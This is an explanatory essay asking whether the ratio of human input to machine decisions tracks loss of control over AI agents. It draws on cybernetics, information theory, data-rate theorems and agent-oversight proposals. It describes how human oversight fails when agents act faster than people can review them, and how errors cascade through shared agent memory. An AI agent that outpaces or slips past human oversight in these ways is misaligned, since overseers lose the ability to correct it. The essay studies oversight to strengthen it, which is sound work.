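# Whether the ratio of human input to machine decisions tracks loss of control

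## What does the ratio compare?

The ratio of human input to machine decisions roughly indicates how much of an automated system's activity comes directly from people. The numerator, human input bandwidth, is the rate at which people's instructions, approvals and corrections reach the system. The denominator, machine decision throughput, is the rate at which automated systems select actions that take effect without a person choosing each one. Spam filters and trading programs have made such decisions for decades. Software agents, which use an AI model to run code, send messages and operate other programs on someone's behalf, now add to the total. A firm can start many more agents in an afternoon, but its staff read and type no faster than before, so the ratio tends to fall wherever agents spread.

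Some writers take the fall in the ratio of human input to machine decisions as a sign that people are losing control. Others reply that a thermostat's owner adjusts it a few times a year and still has a warm house, and that a manager never sees most of her staff's decisions. Who is right depends on what control is and what one counts, neither of which is obvious.

### Setting goals and getting them

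Control engineering rests on the feedback loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setpoint (the target a person has set) and switches the heater on or off. Its next measurement includes the effect of what the heater has just done. A disturbance is anything that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as an open window or a cold night. The loop can counter disturbances nobody foresaw, because it responds to the temperature whatever the cause of the change.

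It would be odd to say that the householder has no control over the room just because the device does all the switching. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that fits this intuition, as the ability to set goals and get them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which rules out reliably winning a fair lottery, and they must not be certain to happen anyway, which rules out making the sun rise. The paper also distinguishes the "entity", which sets a goal, from the "system" it uses to reach that goal. Here the householder is the entity. The thermostat and heater are the system, and the thermostat sets no goals of its own.

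On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control, including the ability to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change or a goal proves unreachable. A householder locked out of the heating settings has lost this ability, even if the heating runs perfectly.

It also needs a working loop. A faulty sensor can ruin the result even when every other part works, and so can a sound decision that arrives too late to act on.

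Variety is the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for the number of distinct states or responses available to a system. A system needs enough variety to respond to the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard doesn't have enough, and neither does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year, because variety covers how often a system can respond as well as how strongly. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a system will actually use matters, so if someone has set a boiler never to run at full power, the unused power does not count.

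The last requirement is that sub-goals be aligned with the goals they serve. A delivery company sets routes and pays bonuses but leaves the steering to its drivers, and it depends on them wanting to arrive on time. A driver can also want to learn the guitar without affecting the company, as long as he practises after work.

The amount of human input is not on this list, but it matters indirectly, depending on the part people play in the loop. If a person has to notice and respond to each disturbance, little input means a slow loop with little variety. If machinery does both, the person may only need to set a dial and occasionally check the thermometer.

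Under this definition, anyone who claims that people have lost control must also say which people, and what they have lost control of. The delivery company, for example, has no say in how a driver brakes, but it may still get its parcels delivered by noon.

### Losing a machine and losing influence

Loss of control, on this definition, is a lasting fall in people's ability to set and achieve goals. Most of the literature on AI uses the phrase more narrowly, for a failure to constrain a particular AI system. Either can happen without the other. An operator who cannot stop a runaway program on an isolated test computer has lost control of that machine and perhaps nothing else she cares about. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. The courts and journals lose some of their ability to do their work, even though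 no machine has taken charge of them and each program involved may have done exactly what its user asked.

Disempowerment is a society-wide loss of control, in which people can no longer collectively influence what happens to them and their institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe its end state as people being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think this could happen without a sudden takeover, as economies, states and cultures stop depending on human participation. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich or grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

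That distinction matters for the ratio, which is a relative measure. If machine activity doubles while people keep doing everything they did before, with the same results, the ratio halves. That drop doesn't show that anyone has become less able to reach a goal.

Disempowerment can also happen on a smaller, personal scale. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found severe potential for such effects in fewer than one in a thousand. Some users went through 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a conversation asking what to write to a romantic partner, and appeared to use the suggested messages with little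 or no change. Any measure that counts input could miss this pattern, because these users supplied a great deal of input but chose very little of what they sent.

### Acts and bits

Acts are easy to count, but a one-word approval and a page of instructions each count as one act. Information theory offers a finer unit, the bit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and measures its information by the logarithm of the size of that set. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. A teletype that can send any of 32 symbols at each step can carry five bits per symbol, because 32 is 2 to the fifth power. Because the measure is logarithmic, two punched cards can store twice as much information as one.

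Shannon distinguishes the capacity of a channel, which is its maximum rate, from the actual rate, which depends on the source that feeds it. A supervisor who presses "yes" or "no" 100 times an hour has a channel of 100 bits an hour but may use far less of it. Human input bandwidth, despite its name, means the actual rate. Shannon's measure also doesn't depend on the meaning of a message, so permission to fix a typing error and permission to delete a customer database can carry the same number of bits.

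When the two answers are not equally likely, the average information per answer is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of requests that the supervisor approves. Entropy is highest, at one bit, when she approves half of them. It is zero when she approves all of them, because her answers then provide no information.

### One office, counted five ways

In a hypothetical office, 50 software agents each take 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. One supervisor answers 100 approval requests an hour. Counted in acts, the ratio of human input to machine decisions is 100 divided by 1,000, or 0.1.

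This figure depends on what counts as a machine decision. The 100 actions that go to the supervisor stay in the denominator because an agent selected each of them and she only approved or rejected it. Someone who thinks that approving an action amounts to choosing it would remove them and get 100 divided by 900, about 0.11.

Now suppose that she approves 95% of the requests. The formula gives about 0.29 bits per answer, so her hour of work contains at most about 29 bits. If she always approves small purchases and always refuses large ones, anyone who knows her habits can predict most answers from the request, so the answers carry less information. A high count also doesn't prove that she is paying attention. A supervisor who rolled a twenty-sided die for each request and refused only when it landed on 1 would also produce 0.29 bits per answer.

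In practice, approval rates vary widely with what people are approving. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. By the entropy formula, an answer to a permission request carries at most about 0.19 bits of information and an answer to a plan about 0.96, though each counts as one act. A firm that replaced a hundred permission requests with twenty plan reviews could therefore cut its human input by four fifths when counted in acts but hardly at all when measured in bits.

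The denominator changes even more. Suppose each agent action is a choice among 32 equally likely options. Then 1,000 actions contain 5,000 bits, and the ratio in bits is about 0.006. But the number 32 is arbitrary, and nobody knows how many realistic options an agent has when it writes an email. With 1,024 options, the ratio would be half as large.

Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are easier to count than decisions because the software logs them. If the agents take 1,000 actions an hour at 500 tokens each, they produce 500,000 tokens, while the supervisor gives 100 one-word answers. But a wordier agent lowers the ratio of human to machine tokens without making any more decisions.

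The ratio could instead count finished tasks. If each task takes 40 actions, the office completes 25 tasks an hour. If the supervisor gives answers on 20 of them, people have some say in 80% of the tasks.

One could also count only the actions that matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of an outside program by an agent) and classed only 0.8% of the actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The classifier was a Claude model, and a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it, so the figure is at best a proxy for the share of actions that matter. In the invented office, it would mean eight such actions an hour. If all eight are among the supervisor's 100 requests, the ratio for consequential actions is 1. If the agents ask her only about trivial actions, it is 0. If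 the requests were drawn at random, she would see, on average, fewer than one of the eight each hour.

| Unit on both sides | Supervisor, per hour | Agents, per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 100 answers | 1,000 actions | 0.1 |
| Bits | about 29 | 5,000 | about 0.006 |
| Tokens | 100 | 500,000 | 0.0002 |
| Finished tasks | 20 with some human input | 25 | 0.8 |
| Consequential actions | 0 to 8 reviewed | 8 | 0 to 1 |

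For the same office on the same afternoon, the ratio ranges from 0 to 1 across the five rows. The last row seems the most informative because it depends on which decisions reach the supervisor. It is also the hardest to fill in, since someone has to judge beforehand which actions are consequential.

### Why the unit has to stay fixed

Every row of the table has the same unit on both sides, so converting both sides to another unit leaves the ratio unchanged. A ratio with mixed units is sometimes easier to get, because some quantities are easier to obtain than others, but its value depends on the units chosen. Dividing the supervisor's 29 bits by the agents' 1,000 actions gives 0.029. If her input is restated in decimal digits, each worth about 3.3 bits, the figure drops to about 0.009, though nothing in the office has changed. Similarly, dividing 100 approvals by 25 finished tasks gives 4,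 which does not mean that people contributed four times as much as the machines. Such figures can be useful as rates (four approvals per task), but they do not compare human input with machine decisions.

Trends need even more care, because what counts as one action can change over time. Suppose an update lets each agent edit ten files in one action instead of ten. The office now logs 100 actions an hour instead of 1,000 for the same work. If the supervisor still answers 100 requests an hour, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 1, even though she has no more influence than before.

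The direction of a trend can depend on which human act is counted. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, human input falls as users gain experience if it is measured by approvals, but rises if it is measured by interruptions. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of its turns (unbroken stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

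Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This rate mixes two units, interventions and sessions, so it doesn't show whether the sessions themselves grew. Counting individual tool calls creates a different distortion. Anthropic acknowledges that jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, make up more of the sample than jobs that take only a few.

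A usable series of these ratios needs a written rule, set in advance, that defines one input and one decision and states which machines are included. If the software changes so much that the rule no longer fits, whoever keeps the series can recount some of the old logs under a new rule. Readers can then compare the two counts for the same period and tell a change in the office from a change in the counting.

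## Why might a falling ratio mean that people are losing control?

The first reason to worry about the ratio of human input to machine decisions is that machines can finish acting before people understand what the machines have done. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that this alone could cause people to lose control. Other writers, some of them before Wiener, have quantified how much a regulator must respond to and how little a person can take in.

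### Criticism that comes too late

After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs that learned from records of past games could beat the people who had written them. Wiener used such a program to counter the common reassurance that people can always step in and change a machine's course, because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in.

He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, given enough time. But the machine may finish its task before they understand it, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

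His simplest example is a car. By the time the driver has noticed the danger and reacted, the car may already have hit a wall. The brakes work and the driver knows how to use them, but she reacts too slowly to control the car.

People also need to know when to act. Wiener compares paralysis with locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot feel the position of his own body, and so cannot stand up either. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to press it is in much the same state.

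In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener adds that even if the master's library held a counter-spell, the boy could have drowned while looking for it. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

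None of these examples depends on how many decisions the machine makes. The bottle factory could fail through a single bad decision that nobody revisits. Delay ruins the owner, so a low ratio matters to Wiener's argument only where it makes people respond too late.

When the ratio falls, actions can pile up faster than people can review them. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions an hour and one person can review 100. The backlog grows by 900 an hour, so 7,200 actions are waiting after an eight-hour day. Even if the agents then stop, the reviewer will need another nine working days to clear the backlog. If the harm from a bad action becomes permanent within a day, she will find most of the bad actions too late to prevent permanent harm.

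Wiener advised people who cannot interrupt a machine to be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. Following this advice would allow a very low ratio, but people could not change their minds later. Chin and colleagues' definition of control includes the ability to reset a goal when circumstances change.

### How much response is enough

Wiener did not say how much human action it takes to keep control. A few years earlier, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had worked out a lower limit with the help of a game for two players. One player stands for disturbance and picks a row of a table. The other stands for the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. With colours in place of Ashby's letters, his table is:

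| Disturbance picks | Regulator picks X | Regulator picks Y | Regulator picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | blue | red | green |
| Row 2 | red | green | blue |
| Row 3 | green | blue | red |

If the regulator's goal is red, it can answer row 1 with Y, row 2 with X and row 3 with Z, and get red every time. It could force blue or green just as easily. Without column Z, the regulator can get green or blue when the disturbance picks row 3, but never red. With only column X left, the regulator has no choice, and the disturbance alone determines the colour.

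Ashby generalises this to any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that every new disturbance calls for a new response. The number of different outcomes is then at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns. If one measures variety in bits, division becomes subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with 32 possible responses (5 bits) to 1,024 possible disturbances (10 bits) will let through at least 32 different outcomes (5 bits), however well it chooses its responses. To hold the outcome constant, it would need 1,024 responses. The law follows from the ways one can fill in a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, so no machine design can get round it.

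A regulator must also learn what the disturbance is and pass on a response, so its capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send him intelligence, each transmitting 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the enemy's ten million. Even if the general knew everything, he could dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits, which is less than 4% of the enemy's variety.

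Ashby reckoned Hitler's power of regulation at "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that Hitler's control over Germany was total. Ashby added that only the future could test his estimate.

If we treat the supervisor of a group of software agents as the regulator and the agents' decisions as the disturbances, then a supervisor whose ratio of human input to machine decisions is falling resembles a general who faces more and more divisions with the same ten signallers. This is probably the best theoretical reason to take the ratio seriously.

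But the comparison depends on two assumptions. One is that each new decision needs a different response. Ashby gives a looser version of the law for tables in which outcomes repeat within a column, because the world absorbs some disturbances without the regulator's help. If each outcome appears 64 times in a column, that removes 6 of the 10 bits in the example above, leaving 4, so a regulator with 5 bits of response has more than enough.

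The other assumption is that machine decisions are disturbances. But a thermostat that switches a heater on is responding to a disturbance on the householder's behalf. Ashby himself shows how a person can control outcomes by setting the target for such a regulator, and how doing so can amplify regulation.

### Ten bits a second

The general's orders ran at about eight bits a second, close to the human limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it.

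An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and she produces about 10 bits a second. Someone reading a presentation aloud at 160 words a minute produces about 13.

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement, because slow fingers and tongues might explain these figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2 to the 65th power arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in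 about 5. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, dispute the figure. They object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. This does little to weaken the argument about control, because reading a machine's report and deciding what to do about it are deliberate acts.

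In the hypothetical office with 50 agents, each agent action produces 500 tokens. If a token averages four characters and each character carries one bit, an action contains 2,000 bits, and a person limited to taking in 10 bits a second needs 200 seconds to read it. She could read 18 of the 1,000 actions taken each hour. This figure is rough, because code and logs may be more or less predictable than English prose, but a supervisor who answers 100 requests an hour is almost certainly skimming.

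People could lose control without becoming any slower if their surroundings sped up. Zheng and Meister argue that people have managed at 10 bits a second because their ancestors settled in an ecological niche where the world was slow enough for that rate to be enough. Snails get by on less for the same reason, but they are too slow to cross a motorway safely. Roads today suit drivers who process 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild the roads for much faster machines, and people will have to keep off.

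### Widening the channel

If people are too slow, a faster connection to machines might help. Elon Musk has proposed one through Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes his plan as a strategy for people to merge with AI through a high-bandwidth link, to guard against a future AI that might decide to wipe out humanity. Zheng and Meister quote Musk as saying that people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is too slow.

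Zheng and Meister doubt that the fingers limit how fast people communicate. The cube and card results suggest that people take in information about as slowly as they put it out, so an electrode that bypasses the hands would still be limited by how fast the person thinks. They predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second with such an electrode, and they suggest that he could use a telephone instead. At 10 bits a second, a person could choose any one of 1,024 actions in the next second. Zheng and Meister suggest that people feel faster than they are because all these possible actions seem to be happening at once.

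Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doesn't rule out that the brain produces plans faster than existing estimates suggest, because those estimates come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang also accepts that interfaces that predict a user's words can save some effort. But an implant may record a huge amount of neural activity without revealing what its user means to say. Several words may be active in her brain while she is still choosing among them, and Jiang argues that a decoded word becomes her own expression only when she selects and confirms it.

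Confirmation is especially important for control because if a decoder guesses an instruction and sends it before the user confirms it, the decoder has made the decision. The link would seem to carry more human input, but the extra instructions should count toward machine decision throughput.

Present devices are also far from providing such a link. Zheng and Meister cite a record-setting implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. Implants like this can greatly help paralysed people, but anyone who can type already has a faster channel. Even a link ten times faster than typing would only offset a tenfold increase in machine decisions.

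### Oversight as an inequality

Ashby's law has recently returned in writing about software agents. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for how companies should govern their agents, write the condition for human oversight as:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V_human is the variety of responses people can supply, V_agents is the variety of agent behaviour that needs regulating, and G is the gain from tools that amplify human effort. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, because a team with enough capacity on average can still have too little when many things go wrong at once. If a team could respond to 100 kinds of situation and its agents could produce 10,000, G would have to be at least 100.

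Telukunta and colleagues think companies will find this increasingly difficult. Once a firm has automated the release of new agents, it can add them as fast as it finds uses for them. Agents that share memory and tools can also affect one another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, about a hundred times as many. If the gain stays the same while the number of agents grows, the inequality eventually fails, and it fails sooner as a firm gets better at deploying agents.

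The inequality is difficult to check because a firm would need to know how many meaningfully different things its agents can do, which is as hard as counting the realistic options for an email. The growth in pairs is a worst case, since many agents in a real company never interact.

More importantly, G already covers part of the reply to the argument, because it includes automated triage, summaries, rules that send only exceptions to people, and AI-assisted supervision. If these work, a few people can oversee many machine decisions, so a low ratio of human input to machine decisions doesn't by itself show a loss of control. Better oversight may even lower the ratio. A triage program that dismisses 9,900 of 10,000 alerts adds 9,900 machine decisions. It may also give a supervisor her only chance of seeing the 100 that matter, although she has to trust that it dismissed the right alerts.

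In *The Supervision Paradox*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Naito (2026) gives far less weight to amplification. Naito argues that someone must still verify the output of any checking tool, so tools cannot raise the limit on how much people can examine. The law holds people liable for what AI systems produce, and commercial pressure keeps increasing the volume of output. Once that volume exceeds the human limit, people keep signing off on decisions they can no longer examine. Naito adds that better systems may make this worse, because supervisors check less carefully as they come to trust them.

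Naito's remedy is to cap the machines' output at the rate people can process. This would hold down the ratio's denominator, for instance by limiting how many AI-assisted cases a doctor or judge may approve in a day. The proposal covers only fields where errors are very harmful and no formal method can verify an answer. Drafting routine documents and proving theorems would be exempt.

An invented example about drug approval carries much of the argument. A regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, which makes one a year. AI then raises the number of applications to 100,000, while better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%. The regulator is now ten times more accurate, but it approves ten harmful drugs a year. (It presumably approves many more useful ones too, which the example leaves out.)

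Naito cites patent filings in Japan as a real example of a surge in volume. They reached about 82,000 in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times the previous month's figure. Naito attributes the jump to AI drafting tools, arguing that the number of people filing patents could not have tripled in a month. One month's filings are weak evidence, and they don't show how many errors the examiners missed.

The preprint's reasoning also has a gap. Naito argues that total losses must grow without limit as output grows, because no language model can reach an error rate of zero. But an error rate can stay above zero and still fall as fast as the volume rises. If it is one in a thousand at 1,000 decisions and one in a million at a million decisions, the expected number of errors is one in both cases. The argument holds only if the error rate falls more slowly than that.

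### The argument in five premises

Wiener's point about delay, Ashby's limit on regulators and the slowness of human thought fit together into a single argument:

1. People would want to change some share of the decisions that machines make on their behalf, if they understood them.
2. To keep control, people must find and correct those decisions before the harm becomes permanent.
3. People can make only so many corrections an hour, and better tools raise that number slowly at most.
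4. The number of machine decisions has no comparable limit and is growing quickly.
5. The share of decisions that need correcting does not fall fast enough to make up for this growth.

If all five premises are true, then after some point people fail to overturn more and more unwanted decisions. They become less able to achieve the goals they have set, which is a loss of control unless something reverses the trend.

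A simple model makes the argument easier to test. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real office. Let c be the number of decisions that people can correct in an hour, N the number that machines make in an hour, and q the correction need, meaning the share that people would want changed if they understood them. The machines then produce q × N decisions an hour that need correcting. People can keep up only while c is at least as large as q × N, or equivalently while:

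c/N ≥ q

Suppose that people can correct 20 decisions an hour. If machines make 1,000 decisions an hour, people can keep up as long as no more than 2% need correcting. If machines make 10,000 an hour, the limit falls to 0.2%.

| Machine decisions an hour (N) | Correction need (q) | Decisions that need correcting | Left uncorrected when c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 180 |
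| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 0 |

In the third row, the machines have become four times more reliable, but people are still falling behind, as in Naito's drug example. The share of decisions that need correcting would have to fall tenfold to offset a tenfold rise in the number of decisions.

The quantity c/N is similar to the ratio of human input to machine decisions, but it counts only corrections, including those people could make but don't. A supervisor with nothing to correct might have a low ratio of input to decisions and still have plenty of unused capacity to make corrections.

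The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that people know which decisions to check. If the supervisor picks her 20 decisions at random from 10,000, she will see on average only one in 500 of those that need correcting. Meeting the condition is therefore necessary for control in this model, but not sufficient.

The premise about q is the most open to dispute, because q could fall as N grows. Software may improve, or firms may hand over mostly easy work. q can even fall just because more things are counted as decisions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are bad, and the machines then start logging 9,000 harmless file openings as well. q drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the ratio of human input to machine decisions falls by nine tenths, but the supervisor has exactly as much to correct as before.

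But q could also rise, because errors can spread from one agent to another. Telukunta and colleagues describe a scenario, built from known kinds of failure, in which an agent in an IT department mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password. It records the mistake in a memory that other agents consult. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine devices, and the human staff receive thousands of plausible-looking tickets. If each error causes an average of 0.5 further errors, one original mistake leads to an average total of two errors, including itself. At 0.9 the average total is ten, and at 1 or above it has no upper limit. Adding agents that share a memory could raise the number of further errors each error causes, and so raise q.

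Even so, the staff in this scenario may not need to make thousands of corrections. If someone traces the trouble to the shared memory and deletes the false record, that single deletion may stop further bad decisions, although the accounts will still need unlocking. The model doesn't account for this possibility because it counts one correction for each bad decision.

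## How can one setting steer thousands of machine decisions?

When a person changes a setting, such as the temperature on a thermostat, every later decision that depends on it changes too, so one act can correct thousands of decisions before the machine makes them.

### One day of heating

Suppose a thermostat's dial has 32 steps and its owner sets it twice a day. If she is equally likely to pick any step, each setting carries five bits, so she supplies 10 bits a day. The thermostat selects whether the heater is on or off every 10 seconds, which makes 8,640 decisions a day. The ratio of human input to machine decisions is about 0.0002 if we count acts, and about 0.001 if we count bits and every decision carries a full bit.

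Now an engineer fits a thermostat that decides every 5 seconds. It makes 17,280 decisions a day, so both ratios halve. The owner can still choose any of the same 32 temperatures, get the one she chooses, and change her mind tonight. Her control is unchanged, or slightly better because the heater responds sooner when someone opens a window.

The engineer could also raise the ratio by slowing the thermostat to one decision a day. The ratio in acts would then be 2, nearly 9,000 times higher than at the start. But the heater would stay on or off for 24 hours at a time, and the owner would have almost no control over the temperature.

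### Amplifying regulation

Ashby explains that a little human input can be enough because a person who wants something regulated can build a machine to respond to each disturbance instead of responding herself.

His example is a heated water bath. In any minute, a draught may cool it, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put a cold object in it. There are 3^400 possible sequences of 400 such disturbances, or about 634 bits of variety, and a person regulating the bath by hand would have to match all of it. But a machine that pairs each of the three disturbances with the right response will respond correctly in whatever order they arrive. There are only 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so choosing the right assignment takes less than five bits.

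Building a real thermostat takes more than that. Ashby supposes that choosing and assembling the parts takes 1,000 bits of selection. If the bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, it needs 36,500 bits of correction a year, about 36 times what the builder put in. Over ten years the factor would be 365, provided the kinds of disturbance stay the same. Over a week it would be 0.7, and adjusting the bath by hand would take less selection than building the thermostat.

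One setting can steer thousands of decisions without breaking the law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough responses to match its disturbances. A regulator cannot magnify its own variety, but it can draw on other sources of variety. Ashby compares this with a crane, whose driver supplies almost none of the energy that lifts the load. The crane doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because the power comes from somewhere else.

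Twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it as mechanics maintaining 2,000 air-conditioners. Each air-conditioner measures the temperature and humidity of its own room, so this information never has to pass through a mechanic. The room measurements and the work of the air-conditioners' designers also contribute to the result, but a ratio that counts only this year's instructions omits them.

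The owner of such a machine depends heavily on other people. In another of Ashby's examples, a man protects his equipment from hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second by choosing a stabiliser from a catalogue of three, a choice of about 1.6 bits. Ashby expects some readers to object that this isn't amplification, because the manufacturer has done nearly all the work. He replies that a crane driver also depends on a power supply. This is a fair reply about amplification, but the dependence still matters for control, because the man can have only what the catalogue offers and may lose even that if the manufacturer stops making it.

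Ashby also suggests that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms, one step further removed. But the doctor can't choose any room's temperature. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, someone has control only if she can set the goal as well as help to reach it. Many people may therefore be necessary to a result that few of them control.

### A bank with 19 bits a year

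A central bank can also affect many decisions by making only a few. Suppose its committee meets eight times a year and picks one of five interest rates each time. Each choice carries at most 2.3 bits, so the committee supplies at most about 19 bits a year. Lenders, firms, households and, increasingly, their software then make millions of decisions about loans and prices that depend partly on that rate.

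To choose the right 19 bits, however, the committee must find out what is happening to prices, wages and jobs. Suppose nine members each spend 500 hours a year reading and take in 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate of the speed of human thought. Together they take in 162 million bits, more than 8 million for every bit they send out. Their staff will have read far more to write the reports the members read.

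The ratio of human input to machine decisions includes only the 19 bits. If the members stopped reading and voted by habit, the ratio would stay the same, but the bank would lose its ability to steer. A few bits of output can be enough for control, but we can infer little from this about how much people must learn before they choose.

The bank also has a harder task than the thermostat owner, because the people who respond to its rate have their own aims and may respond in ways the bank did not intend.

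### The least feedback that works

Neither example shows how small the ratio can safely become. Control theorists have found a minimum for simple systems. Let x be the distance between some quantity and its goal. At each step k, it changes like this:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here u is the correction, w is a new disturbance, and a is the factor by which a deviation changes in one step if nothing corrects it. An uncorrected deviation halves at each step if a is 0.5 and doubles if a is 2.

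When a lies between −1 and 1, old deviations die away. If the disturbances are limited in size, x stays within some range without feedback, although that range may be wider than people would like. When the size of a exceeds 1, deviations grow exponentially without feedback. According to the data-rate theorem, keeping x within a range then requires feedback that carries more than log₂|a| bits per step on average. This threshold is 1 bit when a is 2 and about 0.14 bits when a is 1.1.

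Suppose a controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval, and that the interval stretches by a factor of a at each step. From a message of R bits, the controller can learn which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains x. Its corrections can shift the interval but cannot narrow it, so if there are fewer than a parts, the controller becomes less certain where x is with each step.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, work through a case in which a deviation, x, grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and is disturbed by at most 0.5 in either direction. At each step, the controller receives one bit, which indicates whether x is above zero but not how large the deviation is. If x is above zero, the controller subtracts 1.5, and otherwise it adds 1.5. Suppose x lies between 0 and 2. Growth takes it to between 0 and 3, the disturbance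 widens this to between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it to between −2 and 2. The same reasoning works below zero, so the deviation never exceeds 2 in either direction.

The minimum has odd exceptions. If a is 4, the theorem requires 2 bits a step. But Sahai and Mitter point out that one bit is enough if every disturbance is either 1 or −1, because the bit only has to identify which of the two happened. As with Ashby's water bath, a pattern in the disturbances reduces the information that someone has to supply.

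In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out how many possible messages the sender needs when messages have a fixed size. If a is 1.1, the sender needs two, or one bit. If a is exactly 2, the sender needs three, because two would only just keep up with the doubling and leave no capacity for new disturbances. Nair and Evans had already shown that an average of log₂ a bits is enough if messages can vary in size.

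The method can also handle an occasional huge disturbance. Most of the time, the controller receives only the sign of x. At scheduled moments, it instead receives a bit that shows whether x is still inside its expected range. If x has escaped, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds x. Even with a one-bit channel, the method therefore has to use some bits to check that the usual assumptions still hold.

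The minimum guarantees only that x will not grow without limit. Kostina and colleagues give the tightest range that one bit a step can ensure as B/(1 − a/2), where B is the size of the largest disturbance. Treating several steps as one long step gives the range for a controller that receives an answer less often. With a growth factor of 1.1, the results are:

| Steps between yes-or-no answers | Bits a step | Largest possible deviation, as a multiple of B |
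|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 370 |
| 8 | 0.125 | no limit |

A supervisor who answers every seventh step has technically stabilised the system, but deviations may still be 370 times as large as any single disturbance. People who want a result close to their goal need to supply more input than the minimum for stability, often much more.

### What the minimum depends on

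The number of machine decisions does not appear in the theorem. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) credits earlier work with discovering that the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the rate in that form for a system with many quantities. Quantities that settle down by themselves add nothing to the sum.

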